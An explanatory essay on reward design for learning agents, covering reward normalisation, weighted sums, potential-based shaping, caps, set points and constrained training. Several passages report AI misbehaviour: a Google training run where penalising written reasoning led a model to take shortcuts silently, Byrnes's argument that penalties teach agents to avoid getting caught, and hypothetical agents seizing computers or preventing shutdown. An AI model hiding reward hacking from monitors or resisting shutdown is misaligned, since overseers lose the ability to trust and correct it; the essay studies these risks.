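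Liu and colleagues' method did better than GRPO at using software tools, mathematics and programming. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, it raised accuracy by up to 6.3% for one small model and 2.3% for another, while keeping more of the answers short. In one mathematics run, the reward for correctness began to fall after about 400 training steps with GRPO but kept rising with the new method. The team also tried a simpler change, leaving out the division by the spread. A model trained this way on the software tools task learned to make correct requests but did not reliably learn the format.

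Other teams soon adopted the method. For example, *APE* (2026) used it to train models that rewrite instructions for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) used it to train models that search for information.

Normalising each reward separately does not distinguish every combination of rewards. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers whose rewards each total 1, because two are correct in the wrong format and the third is wrong in the right format. They state that their method gives these answers non-zero signals, but with equal weights the signals cancel and the model learns nothing from them. The signals for correctness are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, and those for format are −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15.

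The method also removes differences in range that the designer may have chosen deliberately. In the experiment with software tools, correctness earned between −3 and 3, and format earned 0 or 1. Suppose one answer scores 3 for correctness and 0 for format, and another scores −3 and 1. Their totals are 3 and −2, so adding first strongly favours the correct answer. Normalising each reward before adding gives both answers a signal of 0. A designer who gave correctness a wider range because it mattered more would have to restore that priority with weights.

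The opposite problem arises when a reward's range is accidental. *Decomposer* (2026), which applies the method to a model that turns music into programs, points out that when rewards are added before they are normalised, those that vary most can dominate even if the designer gave the others substantial weight. Normalising removes both accidental and deliberate differences in scale, so the designer still has to decide how much each reward should count.

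### Why a weighted sum can miss the balanced option

The most common way to combine rewards is to multiply each by a weight and add the results. Suppose an agent has three options, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. If the objectives have weights w and 1 − w, the options are worth 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever w is, one of the first two is worth at least 5, so no weighted sum selects the balanced option.

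Diminishing returns select the balanced option. If the agent adds the square roots of the two scores, the balanced option is worth 4 and the other two are worth 3.16 each. Requiring a score of at least 3 on each objective also works, because only the balanced option qualifies.

Weighted sums do not always favour extremes. Equal weights would select the balanced option if it scored (6, 6). If it scores (4, 4), the agent may do better by alternating between the extreme options, since over two turns it would collect (10, 10) instead of (8, 8). Alternating is an improvement for food and water, but it would be a poor way to combine helpfulness with safety, because a useless but safe answer does not make up for a dangerous one.

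Diminishing returns therefore have to apply to the right quantity, because the choice can change which behavior scores higher. If the agent takes the square roots of its totals after two turns, alternating is worth 6.32 and staying balanced is worth 5.66. If it takes the square roots on each turn and adds them, alternating is still worth 6.32, but staying balanced is worth 8.

Diminishing returns make balance more attractive only when the objectives are on comparable scales. If the designer measured the second objective in units a hundredth of the size, the options would score (10, 0), (0, 1,000) and (4, 400). The sums of their square roots would be 3.16, 31.6 and 22, so the agent would choose the second option.

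#### When one reward is easier to earn

Liu and colleagues found that a model often concentrates on whichever reward is easiest to earn, even if another has a larger weight. Suppose long answers are correct 40% of the time and short ones 10%, and a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 1 for a short one. Long answers then earn 0.4 on average and short ones 1.1. Long answers would earn more only if the reward for correctness exceeded 3.33.

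One remedy is to make the easier reward conditional on the harder one, for example by rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct. If a short answer has a 0.1 chance of being correct and earns a total reward of 2 when it is, it earns 0.2 on average. This is less than a long answer earns, so the model should write long answers. In experiments, making the reward conditional improved performance on the priority objective more than a larger weight did.

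Conditioning makes the sizes of the two rewards matter much less, but they still matter, so Liu and colleagues overstate its effect when they write that it forces the model to maximise the priority reward first. If short answers were correct 25% of the time, they would earn 0.5 on average, and the model would still give up accuracy for brevity. Reducing the brevity bonus to 0.5 would lower that average to 0.375, and long answers would again earn more.

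#### Is a single number enough?

In "Reward is enough" (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising a single reward could produce perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities associated with intelligence. For example, to do well, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would need to recognise dirty utensils, remember where things were and encourage children to make less mess. In "Scalar reward is not enough" (2022), Vamplew and colleagues replied that a single number (a scalar) cannot account for all of biological or artificial intelligence, and that relying on one creates unacceptable risks of unsafe behaviour. They argued for agents that represent several objectives explicitly.

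Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils and getting rid of the family. Glukhov accepts that a designer could add the missing constraints to the reward function, but a person would have to supply them and check them again whenever a toddler or a pet such as a parakeet joined the household.

Glukhov objects mainly to an incomplete reward, and an agent with several incomplete rewards could be just as dangerous. A single reward can represent a balance between objectives, since an agent that maximises the sum of the square roots chooses (4, 4).

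The stronger argument for separate rewards is that only an agent that has learned both scores for each option, rather than just the total, can switch to the first option at once if the second objective suddenly stops mattering. The salt-deprived rats switched to the salt lever in the same way.

Some goals also cannot be expressed as a single reward. In 2023, Bowling and colleagues set out five conditions under which maximising a reward is enough to define a goal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* lists cases that do not meet these conditions, including choices between options that cannot be compared and some preferences about risk.

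In the same paper, Hamidi and Deacon propose a way around the dispute. They argue that a search with a minimal criterion can satisfy many objectives at once, provided that it keeps generating new kinds of candidate. Evolution has produced animals that can fly, see and hear, although its only criterion is survival to reproductive age. In the example with three options, a designer could accept any agent that scored at least 3 on both objectives and encourage variety among those that passed.

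This avoids weights, but the designer still has to set a minimum for each objective or find a single test that depends on all of them. A pass mark also gives no guidance to an agent that is far below it, and treats (3, 3) as equal to (9, 9). The biological comparison is also imperfect, because animals that survive to breed leave different numbers of offspring, so natural selection still acts among those that meet the criterion.

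### Rewards for progress and the penalties that must match them

Designers often add rewards for progress when the final goal is hard to reach. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to balance a bicycle and ride to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point, since it earned a reward on part of every lap and lost nothing on the rest.

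Suppose the goal is 10 metres away and each metre of progress earns 1. Riding straight to the goal earns 10. A circle that takes the cyclist 5 metres closer and then 5 metres back earns 5 per lap, so three laps earn more than reaching the goal. With a penalty of 0.5 for each metre in the wrong direction, each lap would still earn 2.5. A penalty of 1 would reduce this to zero if the agent did not discount later rewards. With a discount factor, γ, of 0.9, moving one metre forward and one back forever would still earn a total of 0.53, because each penalty comes one step later than the reward it should cancel.

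Ng, Harada and Russell solved this problem in 1999. The designer gives each state, s, a number called its potential, Φ(s), which is higher for states that seem closer to success. The extra reward for moving from one state to the next is

extra reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

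Every potential between the first and last cancels. If the task never ends, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. If it ends, the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero. In both cases the extra rewards total −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot affect, so they do not change the best policy.

For the cyclist, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal, so it starts at −10. With γ = 0.9, moving from 10 metres to 9 earns 0.9 × (−9) + 10 = 1.9, and moving back earns 0.9 × (−10) + 9 = 0. Repeating this forever earns a discounted total of 10. Standing still earns 1 per step, which also comes to 10 after discounting, as do the extra rewards for riding straight to the goal. Since the extra rewards are equal, only the original reward for arriving makes one course better than another.

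Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of extra reward will change the agent's best policy for the worse in at least one environment. Rewards of this form leave the best policy unchanged, but a poorly chosen potential can still slow learning, for example by drawing the cyclist into a dead end behind a wall. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for common learning methods, adding these rewards is equivalent to starting the agent's value estimates at the potentials. The potentials therefore give the agent a hint about where to look first, which experience can later correct.

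The homeostatic reward, the fall in an animal's drive, has almost the same form. It can guide behaviour by itself only because it does not multiply the drive after each step by the factor γ. If it did, every course of action would earn the same total.

### Penalties that fall on the wrong thing

A penalty can be the right size and still discourage the wrong behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning a model writes while working towards an answer. A shortcut is a way of earning the reward without properly doing the task. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the proportion of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

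According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the solutions that suggested shortcuts increased by 26% during the run. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it took silently would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would have seen slightly fewer shortcuts even though the total had increased.

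This was one small run, and the model never became a product. Its use of shortcuts might have increased even without the penalty, since models often find them during training. There is stronger evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, the model mentioned them about as often at the end as at the start. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

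A hypothetical example shows why a larger penalty would not have helped. Suppose honest work passes a test half the time, a shortcut passes 90% of the time, passing gives a reward of 1, and mentioning a shortcut brings a penalty of 0.6. The expected reward is then 0.5 for honest work, 0.3 for a shortcut the agent mentions and 0.9 for one it doesn't mention. Raising the penalty to 10 makes mentioned shortcuts much worse but leaves unmentioned ones at 0.9. If the designer instead checks the solutions themselves, and catches and penalizes a proportion d of all shortcuts, the expected reward for a shortcut is 0.9 − 0.6d. Honest work is then better when d is above two-thirds, or above 10% if the penalty is 4.

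In *Reward Function Design*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a penalty for lying and stealing looks the same to a learning agent as a penalty for *getting caught*. An agent that sometimes breaks rules undetected, and gets more reward as a result, will learn that undetected rule-breaking is good. Byrnes expects this problem with any reward function that depends only on behaviour and its visible effects, which includes nearly all those in use.

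Byrnes thinks human brains have a partial solution. If the sight of a large spider were the only punisher, people could avoid the punishment by closing their eyes. Byrnes suggests that the brain learns to extend the punisher to situations where a person *believes* a spider is nearby. Human social instincts may work similarly, so that people can feel ashamed of something nobody else saw. An artificial version would base some rewards on the agent's internal activity as well as its behaviour.

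This is a hypothesis about the brain, and copying it could recreate Google's problem inside the agent. If a penalty depends on a detector that reads the agent's internal activity, training may favour deception that the detector misses. The two cases might differ, because written reasoning is probably easier than internal activity to change without changing behaviour.

### Limiting how much an agent seeks

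Pursuing an imperfect measure without limit can undo the good achieved by pursuing it a little. Suppose a designer rewards x, but the real benefit is x − x²/40. The benefit rises to 10 when x is 20, returns to zero when x is 40 and falls to −150 when x is 100. An agent rewarded for x would raise it to 100 if it could. Capping the reward at 20 would remove the incentive to go further, but a cap of 50 would still allow the benefit to fall to −12.5.

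Language models show a similar pattern. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained language models to get high scores from a reward model, which was trained to imitate a more reliable "gold" reward model. As training continued, the imitation's scores kept rising, while the gold model's scores rose and then fell.

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta argue in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that designers should give agents several goals with set points, like those animals have for temperature or hunger. A set point penalises an agent for exceeding its target, whereas a cap only gives it no further reward. Each goal with a set point has a best range, so the agent gains less by pursuing any of them to an extreme. For goals without a natural upper limit, such as profit, Pihlakas and colleagues recommend diminishing returns.

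Caps can also correct the weighted sum that missed the balanced option. If scores above 4 add nothing, the three options become (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4), and the last has the highest sum under any positive weights. A cap of 9 would be too high with weights of 0.5 each, because the extreme options would have a sum of 4.5 and the balanced one 4.

#### Language models with set points

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models respect such limits. They gave simple tasks, described in text, to two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model attempted each task ten times, with 100 steps per trial, and saw its rewards after every step.

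Both models largely succeeded at keeping one quantity near a target despite random disturbances. When they had to manage two independent quantities, they often began well but then pushed one far beyond its target, even though the reward fell as the excess grew. In one trial, GPT-4o mini added 15 units to the second quantity, then 20, then 25, and by the 99th step was adding 325. That quantity ended up nearly 11,000 units above its target, while the first stayed close to its own.

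In another task, the models divided 10 units per step between two goals with diminishing returns. In one trial, Haiku split the units fairly evenly for a few steps, then gave them all to the first goal and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint to balance the goals helped considerably, but GPT-4o mini still finished one trial with totals of 125 and 1,105.

Diminishing returns may be only a weak deterrent here. If the reward were the sum of the square roots of the totals, Haiku's result would be worth only 9% less than an even split. But this can't explain the runaway quantity in the other task, because the excess itself was penalized in that task.

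Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest two explanations for the failures. Developers may train models on weighted sums of rewards, where pursuing one objective is often enough, and the models may copy their own recent actions. The escalating sequence of 15, 20 and 25 fits the second explanation well, but the experiment tested neither. The published results give examples of failures but no overall scores, so they don't show how common the failures were. Much more capable models may also behave differently.

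The models had not been trained on these rewards, so the tests provide little evidence about what training with set points would achieve. They show that describing a limit to a model and reporting a falling reward when it exceeds the limit may not be enough to make it stop.

#### Thresholds in training

Constrained training builds limits into learning by maximising one reward while keeping another measure within a threshold. Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route worth 10, with a 2% chance of a crash, or a slow route worth 4 with no risk. The designer will accept crashes on up to 1% of trips. With a fixed penalty below 300 for a crash, the robot should always take the fast route, and with one above 300 it should always take the slow route. (At 300, the expected penalty on the fast route is 6, the same as its advantage.)

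A constrained method raises the penalty when crashes exceed 1% and lowers it when they fall below that limit. The penalty moves towards 300. The robot can meet the limit by taking each route half the time, for an average of 7. The designer chooses an acceptable crash rate, which is often easier to judge than a penalty, and training finds the penalty that produces it.

Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University introduced in 2023, applies this idea to language models. It scores helpfulness and harm separately, then adjusts the weight on harm during training to keep harm below a limit. The same year, Moskovitz and colleagues estimated the point at which raising each of a model's rewards stopped improving its conversation. They used these points as caps and trained the model to stay near them. The right cap for one reward depended on the others, so they could not set each one separately.

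#### Making sure of the target

An agent with a capped reward may still take drastic action to make sure it reaches the cap. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that had to make a million paperclips. After making them, it could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, so it might keep using resources to check.

Suppose the AI receives 1 for meeting its target, thinks there is a 1% chance that it has miscounted, and can halve the remaining doubt with each check. The first check adds 0.005 to its expected reward, the second 0.0025 and the third 0.00125. Every further check still adds something, so without a cost the AI never has a reason to stop. If each check costs 0.001, it should stop after three. But the designer has to think of each cost and include it. If the AI can make its checks more reliable by taking over someone else's computers, and nothing in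 its reward penalizes that, capping the reward at 1 will not prevent it.

Set points can also reward drastic action. A penalty for making too many paperclips stops an AI from making spares, but not from checking the ones it has made. An agent that has to keep a room at 20 °C could gain by locking the windows or by preventing anyone from switching it off. Having several set points helps if the designer has included one that drastic action would push out of range.

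Capping the reward can still reduce an agent's incentive to take drastic actions. Suppose reaching the target earns a reward of 1, and a drastic action guarantees success but carries a penalty of 0.05. An agent that already has a 99% chance of success would gain only 0.01 before the penalty, so it should not take the action. If its chance were 60%, it would gain 0.4 and should take it. An uncapped agent might take the action in either case, because there is always more reward to obtain. Caps therefore offer the most protection when the target is easy to reach by ordinary means, and little when it is ambitious.

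Thresholds raise the same concern, since a robot that must keep crashes below 1% might block the road to other traffic. Byrnes also considers stopping training before the agent's motives fit its reward function too closely. A fully trained agent may exploit every error in the reward, while one whose training stopped early might retain a rougher but safer idea of what its designers wanted. Byrnes thinks stopping all such learning after a set time would be too crude. It would also leave the agent free to take drastic action to pursue whatever goals it had learned by then.

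Another of Byrnes's proposals addresses drastic action more directly. An AI that makes paperclips would rate each plan on how many paperclips it would produce and how well it fits the idea that "the humans will remain in control". The second rating covers the whole plan, so a plan to take control and return it later would still rate poorly.

How the AI combines the ratings matters as much as what they measure. Byrnes suggests "a weighted average or something more complicated", but a weighted average could rank a plan that scored 10 for paperclips and 0 for human control above one that scored 4 for each. Requiring a minimum score for human control would rule out the first plan, as long as the AI still recognised a loss of control in plans unlike any it had met in training.
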